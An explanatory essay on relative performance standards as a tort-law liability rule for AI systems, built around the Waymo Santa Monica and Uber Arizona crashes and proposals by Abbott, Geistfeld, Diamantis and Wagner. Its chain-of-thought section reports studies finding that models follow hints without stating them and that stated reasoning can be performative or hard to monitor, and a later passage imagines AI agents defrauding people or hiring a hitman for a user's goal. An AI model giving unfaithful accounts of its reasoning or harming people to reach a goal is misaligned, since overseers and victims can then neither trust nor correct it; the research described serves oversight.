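# Relative performance standards as a liability rule for AI systems

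## What does it mean to judge an AI system by comparison?

A relative performance standard is a liability rule that makes a company pay for the harm its AI system causes when the system does worse than a comparator. The comparator may be people doing the same task, rival AI systems, or a pool of both. The rule would belong to tort law, which decides when one party must compensate another for an injury. It would compete there with the older approaches of negligence, strict liability and product liability. Driving and medical diagnosis are the usual examples, because people already do both and someone keeps at least a rough count of their errors.

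A crash in Santa Monica, California, makes the differences easier to see. At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old who was crossing midblock in a school zone, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car had just dropped off a passenger and was empty. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries, according to *ODI Resume* (2026), the document with which NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the car's speed as about 17 mph before it braked and under 6 mph at impact.

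Suppose the child's family sued for damages. What would a court need to find out?

### What the older rules ask

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The usual standard, according to Lawfare, is what a "reasonably prudent person" would have done, and a jury ordinarily decides it. Judge Learned Hand expressed this standard as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Strictly, P should be the reduction in probability that the precaution would achieve. Suppose that crawling past schools at drop-off time would cost a hypothetical robotaxi fleet $200,000 a year in delay and prevent one injury every four years, with a loss of $1 million per injury. The precaution would prevent $250,000 a year in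 expected harm, so a careful company would take it. If it cost $300,000 a year, the company would not have to.

Juries seldom do the calculation. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholar Ramakrishnan quotes the California instruction, which tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. When nobody is driving, the jury has to apply that standard to the company, and Ramakrishnan argues that the court should look at the developer's conduct in testing, releasing and monitoring the system. NHTSA looks for safety defects and awards no damages, but it asks a similar question. It wants to know whether one car, on one morning, "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the hour and the children present.

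Strict liability requires no comparison, because the company pays if its car caused the injury, however well the car drove. The company still has a reason to be careful, since any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents saves it money. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) gives early aviation as the canonical case of a new technology that the law treated this way, at a time when its use had grown faster than anyone's understanding of the risks. An English judgment of 1880, *Powell v. Fall*, gives the old rationale that a dangerous machine should stop running if it cannot earn enough to pay for the damage it does.

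Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability for AI is that a useful machine may also do good for which nobody pays its owner. A company that bears all of an activity's costs but collects only some of its benefits will do too little of it, or do it too cautiously. One example is a medical chatbot that gives a plausible but wrong diagnosis. If the developer must pay for every death caused by such errors, it may withhold a tool that would have prevented more deaths than it caused. The law-and-economics scholar Steven Shavell would keep strict liability and subsidize the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan doubts that this can work, because a general subsidy doesn't reduce the company's incentive to suppress any particular answer that might lead to a lawsuit. The objection also applies to driverless cars if they really are safer than human drivers, since much of the benefit then goes to pedestrians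 who never bought a ride.

Product liability sits somewhere between the two. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products, and the claim here would concern a design defect, a fault in the plan that every unit shares. For example, about 3,067 vehicles have the same generation of Waymo's driving system, according to NHTSA. Courts use two tests for design defects. Under the risk-utility test, they weigh the dangers of the design against its benefits, giving considerable weight to whether a safer alternative was feasible and what it would have cost. Under the California instruction that Ramakrishnan reproduces, once the plaintiff shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The risk-utility test is close to Hand's calculation, applied to a product instead of a person.

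The consumer-expectations test asks instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. It suits a passenger better than a child on the street, who bought nothing and had no expectations about the car's software. Ramakrishnan cites a case in which a third party turned fertilizer into a weapon. A federal appeals court dismissed the claim against the manufacturer, reasoning that the fertilizer was no less safe than a farmer would expect. Product liability is also hard to apply to the Santa Monica case because it covers products that a company sells or distributes, and Waymo keeps its cars and sells rides.

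### The comparative rule and its four choices

Under a relative performance standard the court would spend little time on the SUV or the school. It would want the record of the whole fleet. Let H be the number of harms the system has caused and E its exposure, meaning the amount of activity over which those harms occurred. The system's rate of harm is then

r = H / E

and the company is liable when r > b, where b is the baseline, the rate that the system must not exceed. If a fleet injures 60 pedestrians in 100 million miles, r is 0.6 per million miles. Against a baseline of 0.5 the company is liable, and against a baseline of 0.7 it is not.

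The formula is fairly simple. Nearly all the difficulty lies in the four choices needed to apply it: what harm to count, what unit of exposure to measure it against, which baseline to compare it with, and what consequence should follow.

The result depends first on which harms H includes. By the company's own figures, given in testimony to the US Senate in 2026, Waymo's fleet had 12 times fewer injury-causing crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, 10 times fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 5 times fewer injury-causing crashes of all kinds. The choice of H also includes whether to count crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo's public safety data count crashes regardless of who was to blame, so the total includes those in which another driver hits a Waymo car from behind. Some harms have no reliable human benchmark. About 43% of the collisions that Waymo reports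 to the regulator change the car's speed by less than 1 mph, enough for a dent or a scratch, and the company says it cannot estimate a human benchmark for these with high certainty. People do not report every such collision, so a rule that counted every contact would have r but no reliable b.

For cars, exposure usually means miles, but a mile past a school at drop-off time is much more dangerous to children than a mile of empty suburban road. A company could therefore improve its rate just by driving more on empty suburban roads. One remedy is to narrow the reference class, the set of actors and tasks from which the baseline comes, to city streets or school zones, for example. Another is risk adjustment, a statistical correction for the fact that some actors face harder cases than others. The narrower the class, the fewer miles and injuries it contains, and the more r depends on luck.

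An AI system can be compared with people (a human baseline), with other AI systems (a peer baseline) or with all the people and AI systems that do the task (a pooled baseline). Each baseline can be defined in several ways. For example, "human performance" might mean that of an average driver, a competent one or an ideal one. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes a pooled baseline, under which an AI system counts as negligent if it injures people at a higher rate than human and AI actors taken together.

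Finally, a relative standard must set what a company owes when its system exceeds the baseline. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the company pays for all the harm its system caused if the rate of harm is above the baseline, and nothing otherwise. Under an excess-harm rule, it pays only for the harm beyond the baseline. Suppose a system injures 60 pedestrians in 100 million miles and the baseline is 0.5 injuries per million miles. The all-or-nothing rule charges the company for 60 injuries and the excess-harm rule for 10. But no one can tell from the rate which 10 pedestrians a system at the baseline would have spared. A court could award each of the 60 a sixth of their loss, though they may find that unfair.

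A rate above the baseline could also have a weaker effect. It might create a presumption of negligence that the company could rebut, or it might be one piece of evidence among others. Under existing law, a plaintiff could probably hope for no more than the second. In the technology cases that Hurwitz and Lu surveyed, judges almost never treated compliance with an outside benchmark as decisive unless a statute required it. Basing liability on r and b alone would therefore most likely need legislation, which Diamantis, in an interview about the proposal, expected to come from the states.

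### A fleet's rate and a single accident

Tort law already compares a defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person. Relative performance standards for AI systems change the unit of comparison. Waymo's response to the Santa Monica crash includes both the traditional and the new kind of comparison.

One comparison concerns the accident itself. Waymo says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit the child at about 14 mph, whereas its own car had slowed to less than 6 mph. A negligence court could use this comparison, and it is good evidence that the car braked well. It is less useful to the regulator, NHTSA, because the "same situation" appears to include arriving beside the double-parked SUV at 17 mph. A large part of what NHTSA wants to know is whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly so near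 a school, with children about.

The other comparison is the one Waymo gave the Senate, that its cars have 12 times fewer injury-causing pedestrian crashes than human drivers. That figure doesn't depend on what happened in Santa Monica, and one more minor injury would barely change it. If b were the human rate and r a twelfth of it, the child's family would have no claim under an all-or-nothing rule, whether the car had driven impeccably or had failed to see the child.

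In Corporate Crime Reporter's 2024 interview *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, the interviewer asks whether there is really no liability when a self-driving car malfunctions and kills someone, if the system meets the standard. Diamantis replies that if it produces fewer accidents than the baseline, "then the answer is yes."

Ordinary negligence law treats people differently. A driver who runs a red light and hits someone is liable for that crash, even with a spotless thirty-year record. The case for treating a fleet otherwise is that all of its cars run on the same software, so the crash and the many crashes avoided result from the same set of decisions. A change that prevented this injury might cause two others elsewhere. A court that judged the company on the injury alone would overlook the crashes the software avoided.

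That is a reasonable argument about incentives but a much weaker one about compensation, since the injured child gets nothing from other people being spared injury. It also assumes that the average hides nothing important. A fleet could be excellent overall and still be bad at one thing, such as driving past schools. A court hearing a negligence case might find that weakness, but it wouldn't show up in a fleet-wide rate.

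The rule can also make a company pay for a crash that no driver could have avoided. This happens if the company's crash rate is above the baseline, H counts crashes regardless of fault, and the rule is all-or-nothing. Such a rule works like strict liability for companies above the baseline and like no liability for all others.

### Rules that look similar

A technical safety rule specifies what people must do or build, such as keeping to the speed limit, fitting headlights or testing brakes in a certain way. Breaking such a rule can establish negligence without further argument, a doctrine known as negligence per se. Hurwitz and Lu stress that following it is only a minimum and seldom protects a defendant from liability. Waymo's car was going 17 mph, which was below the limit if the 25 mph that the NTSB gives for the area applied at that hour, but a jury could still find that speed too fast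 for the circumstances. A relative performance standard doesn't prescribe speed or equipment. It also differs from a fixed numerical target, such as a law that permanently allowed 0.5 injuries per million miles. That law would regulate results, but it wouldn't compare anyone's results with anyone else's, and the target wouldn't change as others improved.

A duty to use AI would make a doctor or a driver liable for *failing* to rely on a system that does the job more safely. The classic precedent for a duty to adopt new technology is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which Judge Learned Hand found tugboat owners negligent because their boats carried no radio receivers and so missed the warning of a storm. Someone might well favor both this duty and a relative performance standard, but the standard applies to the company behind the AI system, not to the person who drives their own car.

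The same case shows how a relative performance standard differs from a defense of industry custom. Many tugs of the time had no radios, but Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting available technology. Custom has since counted as evidence of reasonable care without settling the question, although medical malpractice law defers much more heavily to the practice of the profession. Custom concerns what firms do, whereas a relative performance standard measures how their systems perform. Under that standard, a company's liability would depend on whether r exceeded b, regardless of whether it followed industry custom. A peer baseline makes the two approaches more alike, though. If every robotaxi company drove too fast past schools, each could match the others' injury rate and avoid liability, even though the whole industry had lagged in the way Hand said the tugboat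 owners may have.

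## Why judge results instead of the system's reasoning?

When an AI system hurts someone, a court could look at how the system reached its decision, how the company built and supervised it, or how often it does harm. A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 left some record of all three. An Uber test car, driving itself with a human operator on board, struck a woman pushing a bicycle across a four-lane road. Tilley's *Just Strict Liability* uses the NTSB's investigation to describe what the software did. In the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, it switched between classifying the woman as a vehicle, an unidentified object and a bicycle. It did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the collision.

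That is the system's reasoning, if a car can be said to reason, and it is separate from the company's conduct. Uber had put on the road a system that could not anticipate pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and had programmed it to wait one second after detecting a hazard before braking or steering, so that it would not overreact to false alarms. As for results, Uber's records list 38 crashes and other incidents between September 2016 and March 2018, and the Uber car was the striking vehicle in two of them. Calculating a rate would also require the number of miles driven.

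Under a relative performance standard, liability would depend only on the injury rate, not on the software's errors or the engineers' choices. The main argument for this is practical. In Arizona, a federal agency reconstructed what happened, and it could do so because the software had labeled objects as it went. A patient misdiagnosed by a chatbot usually has neither an agency to investigate nor such a record. Even Ramakrishnan, who opposes statistical baselines, concedes that a model may produce a diagnosis without any intelligible deliberation. It is then very hard to establish whether the model reasoned carelessly, and the question may not even make sense. Injuries and miles are much easier to count, and Diamantis told Corporate Crime Reporter that the states already collect a lot of the data his standard would need.

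### Can anyone read the reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If that text reflected what really drove the answer, a court could read it to learn why the system answered as it did. Researchers often test this by adding a hint about the answer to the question, then checking whether the model follows the hint and whether its chain of thought mentions it. According to the review in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 both found that models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it. Such a chain of thought would mislead a court because it gives a plausible account of the answer but omits the cause.

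Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without that training. The study used only one kind of hint and one benchmark. Two 2025 studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. A chain of thought might therefore be decent evidence of how a model reached a hard diagnosis, but poor evidence of how it reached an easy one. However, Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that the text can often be "performative", with the model still writing long after it has settled on its answer.

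An expert witness could also test the stated reasoning. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test that changes the factors presented as decisive in the chain of thought and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If a chatbot's stated reason for ruling out a heart attack was that the patient was 25, the expert could resubmit the case with a patient of 60. Anyone with access to the same version of the model could run this test. But it only checks the stated reasons, so it could miss a factor that the chain of thought never mentions.

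Finding such a factor may require looking inside the model. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate a model's internal activity into words at each step of its writing, then train a classifier on those words to identify where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. According to the paper, existing methods can detect unfaithful reasoning but explain little about how it develops. The approach works across different datasets and types of model. It would still be awkward evidence, because a jury would have to rely on both the translation of the model's computation and the classifier's output.

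The companies have become less ambitious about explaining their models. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term effort to understand neural networks fully and now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of Lindsey's reasons is that models now do more of their thinking without putting it into text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK government's AI Security Institute warned in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could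 degrade as AI develops.

Investigators can still learn something about an AI system's reasoning. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's investigations of misbehavior by its own models often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. But a company studying its own model has complete access and specialist staff. An injured person would have to get that access through litigation and then find someone able to use it.

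There is a good case against making liability depend on a reading of the system's reasoning, but it doesn't show that liability should depend on rates instead. Jurors can't read a driver's mind either, and negligence law deals with this by looking at what the driver did. For an AI system, the obvious equivalent is to look at what the developer did.

### The developer's conduct

Ramakrishnan thinks courts should judge an AI system's results instead of its reasoning. The argument is mainly against vicarious liability, under which a developer would answer for its model's "negligence" much as an employer answers for an employee's. Suppose a user asks a model whether a certain mushroom is edible, is told that it is, eats one and falls seriously ill. If the model made the answer up, a court might call the model negligent, as it would a professional who invented advice. But if the model took the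 answer from a database that its developer supplied, the court would have to decide whether the model should have relied on the database. Ramakrishnan finds it absurd that the developer might escape liability because the model's reliance was reasonable, when the developer may have been careless in supplying the information.

In another example, a company has two chatbots on its website. A user says things to one of them that suggest she is suicidal. A week later she asks the other about tall buildings nearby, and it tells her. The second chatbot had no record of the earlier conversation, so its answer may have been reasonable. For Ramakrishnan, the question is whether the company could and should have watched for such warnings and kept all of its models from giving her the information, regardless of which one she was talking to.

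These examples are good arguments against judging the model as if it were a person, but weaker ones against a rule based on rates. A count of poisonings includes both wrong answers from the database and invented ones, so the rule doesn't make the distinction that Ramakrishnan objects to. The rule can also handle the chatbot example, provided that the court adds up harm across the whole company. If the court kept a separate rate for each model, it would attribute the death to the second chatbot, although the failure was that nothing connected the two chatbots.

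The two approaches give different results when a careless company has a good safety record. Suppose a developer never checks its mushroom database, but its users still poison themselves less often than people with field guides. A poisoned user could recover under negligence by showing that a cheap check would have caught the error, but not under a relative performance standard with field guides as the baseline. It is hard to see why the company should escape liability, and if it expects its users' poisoning rate to stay below the baseline, an all-or-nothing rule gives it no reason to start checking.

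But the user would have to know about the database. The main weakness of judging conduct is that the company holds the evidence about its testing and monitoring. Ramakrishnan acknowledges this problem and adds that expert witnesses may be hard to find. Former employees of the AI companies founded many of the leading independent testing organizations, which depend on those companies for access to the models.

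Ramakrishnan's remedy is a malfunction doctrine, modeled on an old rule that lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that carelessness usually causes. A plaintiff who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way, for instance by encouraging a user's suicide, could reach the jury without further proof of carelessness. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Some plaintiffs have already found evidence of a developer's conduct to cite in their complaints. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, claims that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. But that case involves a death and possible punitive damages, and few lawyers would investigate a modest injury as thoroughly.

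The malfunction doctrine also works best when the failure is obvious. An ordinary misdiagnosis is not an obvious failure, since good doctors and good models also misdiagnose patients. One wrong answer is little evidence of whether the developer took care, but the model's error rate might show that it makes far too many mistakes. Judging results is probably most useful for errors of this kind.

However, judging results gives plaintiffs less reason to investigate a company's internal decisions. Ramakrishnan notes that such investigations, which plaintiffs have reason to pursue when they must prove carelessness, have probably helped to expose dangerous products in other industries. That point is about strict liability, but it applies equally to rates, because nobody needs the internal documents if the case is decided on r and b.

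### The victim who gets nothing

Diamantis accepts that no one may be liable when a malfunctioning car kills someone, if the fleet beats the baseline. Even where AI is a great improvement, it could leave many victims without compensation. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, imagines a hospital that cuts its misdiagnosis rate for cancer screenings from 10% to 5% by using an AI tool. In 1,000 screenings, errors fall from 100 to 50. But machines make different mistakes from people, so most of the 50 patients misdiagnosed with the tool would probably have been diagnosed correctly without it. They are worse off because the hospital adopted it, and Selbst expects them to have no recourse.

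Selbst discusses doctors and other professionals who use AI tools. Under ordinary negligence law, they will often have acted reasonably in relying on a tool that makes fewer mistakes. A relative performance standard would excuse the developer as well. Selbst argues more broadly that negligence law judges individuals, and that a statistical improvement doesn't settle what anyone owes a particular patient.

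The strength of this objection depends partly on whether tort law exists to prevent accidents or to give redress to people who have been wronged. Defenders of the standard can fairly reply that negligence law already leaves people without compensation when the person who hurt them was being careful. It is harder for them to explain why someone hurt by a real malfunction should get nothing because the same system did well elsewhere.

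Tilley goes further and argues that a company can wrong people by using a machine even if it is safe on average. A human driver who sees a child near the road can guess what the child might do and slow down. On this account, members of a community owe each other that kind of attention, and tort law exists to support it. Someone who sets off dynamite gives up the ability to provide it, since the explosion can't notice who is in the way. Tilley sees this as the reason the law holds blasters strictly liable even when they have taken every precaution. Tilley would apply the same rule to fully driverless cars but keep systems that merely assist a driver under negligence, because the driver can still step in. Uber would therefore owe compensation for the Arizona death however safe its fleet was on average.

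If Tilley is right, no accident rate is low enough to defeat a victim's claim. But the theory places great weight on human attention for its own sake. Tilley also argues that algorithms will always struggle to read social situations as people do. Waymo's record with pedestrians has made this harder to believe than it was when Uber's software was mistaking a woman for a vehicle. The theory doesn't depend on this claim, because it treats delegating to an algorithm as wrong in itself. But that implies that a robotaxi company wrongs a pedestrian by sending out a car much less likely to hit her than a human driver, even though it is hard to say what she has lost.

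Tilley accepts that if a community embraces a technology and tolerates its risks, using it is no longer a wrong of this kind, and negligence can apply. On that view, the objection to a relative performance standard would weaken as robotaxis became an ordinary part of city life.

Another reply is to compensate victims separately. Selbst suggests that where society finds AI too useful to give up, it will probably need a way to pay victims that doesn't depend on fault, such as broad insurance. Suppose a fleet injures 40 pedestrians in 100 million miles, against a baseline of 50 over the same distance. The company owes nothing under the relative standard, but if the average loss is $50,000, a levy of two cents a mile would pay all 40 victims in full.

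If each company's payments rise with the injuries its own cars cause, the levy is close to strict liability, and Ramakrishnan's worry about useful systems staying off the market applies again. If every company pays the same amount per mile, victims are compensated, but only the baseline gives companies a reason to improve. Flat-rate insurance is still the best available answer to the compensation problem, though it won't satisfy people who think the company itself should answer for the malfunction. If a legislature enacted the standard before the insurance, victims would get nothing in the meantime.

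### Harms that a rate can miss

Rates work badly for rare catastrophes because the verdict depends mostly on luck. Suppose the baseline for some disaster is one per 1,000 years of operation, and a company runs ten copies of its system for ten years, or 100 system-years in all. If disasters strike independently, a system five times as dangerous as the baseline has about a 61% chance of causing none, which would make the company's record look perfect. A system exactly at the baseline has roughly a 10% chance of causing one, and if it does, its measured rate will be ten times too high.

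A catastrophe could also cost more than the company is worth, which makes the threat of damages a much weaker deterrent. Ramakrishnan points out that a company facing ruin may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. This problem affects every liability rule, and it leads Ramakrishnan to call for regulation before harm occurs. The same article also proposes extra penalties for a developer that caused a catastrophe if it had omitted a safety measure that at least one comparable developer used, and if that measure could plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. Because this rule compares precautions, a court could apply it after a single disaster without comparing rates of harm.

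Some wrongs seem unsuited to a comparison of rates, even when they are common enough to count. Ramakrishnan discusses AI agents that defraud strangers, or even hire a hitman, while pursuing a goal set by a user. Suppose an AI financial agent defrauded its clients half as often as human advisers do. A relative performance standard would excuse its developer, but no court would excuse a human adviser because he defrauded fewer clients than average. Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, AI behavior that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a person did it could be enough to take the case to a jury.

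An average can also hide harm to one group. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 5% of patients in every group, and an AI tool misdiagnoses 3% of a majority group and 15% of a minority that makes up a tenth of patients. In 1,000 cases, the tool makes 27 errors in the majority and 15 in the minority, for an overall error rate of 4.2%. That is lower than the doctors' rate, but the minority's risk of misdiagnosis has tripled. Uneven performance is a known problem in facial recognition, where research cited by Tilley shows that systems used by American law enforcement are less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30.

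Selbst thinks a patient from the disadvantaged group might have a negligence claim if the hospital should have known that the tool was likely to harm her. A legislature could require a separate error rate for each group, but small groups produce unreliable figures. A clinic that saw 20 such patients a year would expect one error at the doctors' rate and three at the tool's. Even if the tool were as good as the doctors, it would make three or more errors in about one year in 13.

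## Should the comparison be with humans, other systems or both?

Waymo would owe the child in Santa Monica nothing under a human baseline, if Waymo's own figures are right. But if the baseline were a hypothetical rival whose cars injured half as many pedestrians as Waymo's, Waymo would owe damages for the same crash, even though its cars hadn't changed.

Legal scholars have proposed several ways to choose the comparator. The older proposals start with human performance, and some add other machines once the technology has improved. The most recent proposal uses people and machines together as the comparator from the start.

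### Abbott's reasonable computer

Abbott (2018) begins *The Reasonable Computer* by objecting that existing law usually holds people liable for accidents only if they were careless, but is likely to hold the supplier of a machine that does the same job strictly liable. A company that replaces drivers with software therefore takes on more liability, even if the software is safer.

Abbott illustrates this with cranes. If a human operator drops a steel frame on a passerby after mistaking where to put it, the operator is liable for carelessness. If the crane tips over because of a flaw, the manufacturer is strictly liable. If a computer runs the crane and makes the operator's mistake, the law treats the accident like the crane tipping over, but Abbott thinks it is much more like the operator's mistake, since the computer is doing the operator's job.

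Under the proposal, a supplier could escape strict liability by proving that its system is safer on average than a person. The court would then apply negligence, comparing what the system did with what a reasonable person would have done. The proposal is milder than a pure relative performance standard because the accident rate would determine only which rule applies, not the outcome of the case. Abbott's example is software that reads medical scans better than physicians overall but is worse at finding lung cancer. Negligence would apply to its supplier, who would still probably be liable if the software missed a lung cancer that a physician should have found.

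A supplier could also lose that benefit. In another of Abbott's examples, Tesla predicts that its self-driving cars will cause one death every 200 million miles, and plaintiffs show that they cause one every 50 million. Strict liability would then apply again. Abbott considers protecting manufacturers that honestly believed their forecasts but rejects the idea, partly because it would give them less reason to monitor their cars' safety.

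More radically, Abbott would judge human drivers by what a computer would have done, once computers are safer and practical to use. Suppose a driver going 40 mph hits a child who runs into the road 150 feet ahead. If the same model of car under automated control would have stopped in about 100 feet, the driver would be liable, even if no human could have reacted in time.

Negligence law already treats some people this harshly. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English court refused to lower the standard of care for a man who was said to lack ordinary intelligence. Slow reflexes don't usually excuse a driver from liability either. Abbott would treat drivers with normal reflexes the same way, except where automation was unavailable or too expensive, as with a perfectly safe car that cost $1 million.

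In Abbott's account, AI systems would eventually be judged against other AI systems. If a self-driving Audi hit a child, a court could consider how quickly self-driving Volvos stop. Abbott says the standard could be based on the customary, the average or the safest technology, but doesn't choose among them. By the time the standard mattered, Abbott expects, computers would cause so few accidents that liability would have little effect on whether companies adopted them.

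This is the weakest part of the argument. Abbott puts American road deaths at more than 37,000 a year. If computers did all the driving at a tenth of the human death rate, they would still kill about 3,700 people a year. Their makers would care a great deal whether the law compared their products with the average system or the safest one.

Much of product liability is already close to negligence, as Ramakrishnan points out, so a supplier accused of designing its software badly would gain less from Abbott's proposed change than the crane example suggests. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, objects more generally to leading experts' calls to upend conventional liability, arguing that they are ahistorical and that accident victims don't need such a change. Casey would keep the inquiry into fault and make it simpler for courts to carry out.

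### Geistfeld's test before release

In 2017 the American tort scholar Mark Geistfeld proposed judging the whole fleet instead of the single crash. Because one operating system in effect drives every car, Geistfeld would evaluate it on the fleet's aggregate data, whatever the circumstances of the particular crash. A manufacturer would meet its duty to design the software with reasonable safety if tests before the product went on sale showed that the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. If b is the rate for conventional vehicles, the fleet passes when

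r ≤ b / 2

The factor of two gives a company a target even when it has no rivals. It also partly compensates for the low standard set by an average that includes drunk and sleepy drivers. British law addresses that problem by using a careful and competent driver as the standard instead.

The test covers only crashes that happen while the operating system is fully functioning, so a company whose car crashed because a sensor had failed could not rely on its fleet's good record. Diamantis, by contrast, would excuse even a fatal malfunction if the fleet's rate was low enough. Excluding malfunctions from the test partly answers the objection that their victims get nothing, but courts would have to decide what counts as a malfunction. Uber's software in Arizona had no provision for a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. A court could call that a malfunction, or find that the software worked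 as designed and the design was bad.

The main objection is that the test comes too early. Deaths are so rare per mile that a company can hardly measure its death rate before it has a large fleet on the road. Suppose conventional vehicles cause one death per 100 million miles. Even if a new fleet killed nobody in testing, the company would need about 600 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was less than half as high. It could measure minor crashes instead, which are much more common, but a low rate of those doesn't guarantee a low death rate. Simulated miles cost little, but the results are only as reliable as the simulation.

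Test results can also mislead when conditions change. Abbott points out that research in California might not capture how drivers in other states react to self-driving cars. Abbott's proposal can account for such differences because plaintiffs may introduce evidence of how a system performed after release. A rule that accepts premarket data as sufficient would miss them unless someone repeated the test under the new conditions.

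A threshold based on conventional vehicles does not rise when technology improves. A fleet twice as safe as conventional vehicles would remain acceptable even if competitors' fleets became ten times as safe. The company would still have other reasons to improve, such as its reputation, but this part of its liability would no longer give it one.

### The European switch to comparable technology

A standard can keep up with technology by changing its comparator. In key finding 19, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), written for the European Commission by the independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, recommends that courts judge an autonomous system mainly by the standard they already accept for human helpers. Once such technology outperforms people, the report recommends judging it by "comparable available technology" that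 its operator could be expected to use.

The group's finding concerns only the vicarious liability of the system's operator, not the liability of the company that built it. In the group's example, a hospital that would have to pay for a surgeon's mistake should not be able to avoid paying by using a surgical robot instead. But in many countries an employer is liable only if the employee misbehaved, so a court needs some way to decide what counts as misbehavior by a robot.

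The case is easy when a robot makes a cut twice as long as a human surgeon would have made. It is harder when the cut is shorter than the surgeon's but longer than the best robots on the market would have made. The experts would treat the harder case like the question of whether the hospital should have bought a better X-ray machine or hired more doctors. The best robot is therefore relevant but not automatically the baseline, since a careful hospital may have good reasons not to buy it.

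The experts discussed the benchmark in some depth without reaching a final conclusion. Citing Abbott, they offered this as the answer that seemed most convincing. They also recommended strict liability for operators of technology that can typically cause significant harm in public places, such as AI-driven robots. Under that recommendation, a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi would probably have a claim without any comparison to a human driver or another system.

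The switch can penalize the safer choice. Suppose surgeons injure 5% of patients in some operation, an older robot injures 4%, and a new robot injures 2%. A hospital with the older robot might be liable because it should have bought the new one. A hospital that still uses surgeons would be judged by the standard for surgeons, even though it injures more patients. A cautious hospital's lawyers might well advise it to wait before buying any robot.

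Abbott avoids this by applying the computer standard to both people and computers, and says explicitly that a computer should not face a higher standard than a human defendant. As a result, a good surgeon becomes liable for failing to perform like a machine. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies reduces this problem by holding a hospital responsible only for failing to use technology that it could be expected to use. That is sensible, but the court must again ask whether the hospital behaved reasonably, which is the question a numerical baseline was supposed to replace.

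### Wagner's two objections

Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, objects to both comparators. In *Robot Liability*, published on Oxford Law Blogs, he considers how a court should decide whether the software in a self-driving car is defective. Wagner says European product liability is not really strict, despite its reputation, because liability requires a defect, and deciding whether there is one involves much the same considerations as negligence. These considerations are difficult to apply to an algorithm that controls a whole fleet.

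One option is what Wagner calls the "human driver test", which compares the algorithm's performance in a given situation with that of a human. Software outperforms people in many ways, but the test is problematic because the accidents software still causes differ from those a human driver cannot avoid.

A hypothetical case shows how this distorts the result. Over some distance, human drivers have 100 crashes and a self-driving fleet has 10. The software is never drunk, tired or distracted, but it sometimes fails to recognize an object that any driver would have noticed. If 8 of its 10 crashes are of that sort, the company is liable for all 8 under the human driver test and gets no credit for the crashes its software avoids. It would face something close to strict liability even though its fleet crashes a tenth as often as human drivers.

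The test can also be too lenient. A car with sensors that work well in the dark might hit a pedestrian whom no human driver could have seen. The car would pass the test because a human driver would have hit the pedestrian too, even though the company could have made it brake in time with a cheap change to the software.

Wagner's argument is a good argument against comparing accidents one at a time. It applies to the stage of Abbott's proposal where a court compares the computer's act with a reasonable person's, and to Waymo's claim that an attentive driver in the same situation would have hit the child harder. But it doesn't rule out comparing rates, because one can compare 10 crashes with 100 even if no crash in one group resembles any crash in the other.

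A human rate has a different weakness, because it is too lenient. A fleet with 99 crashes would pass against a baseline of 100, even if its makers could easily have reduced that to 10. Diamantis rejects a purely human comparison for this reason, arguing that AI can and should outperform people on many tasks.

An alternative is to compare algorithms with one another. Wagner calls this the "system-based concept of product defect" and agrees that it avoids the mistake in the human driver test. But if products are compared with what the technology can achieve, only those running the best algorithm will meet the standard. The manufacturers of all other products will bear the full costs of the accidents their products cause. Wagner doubts that fair competition could survive under such a rule.

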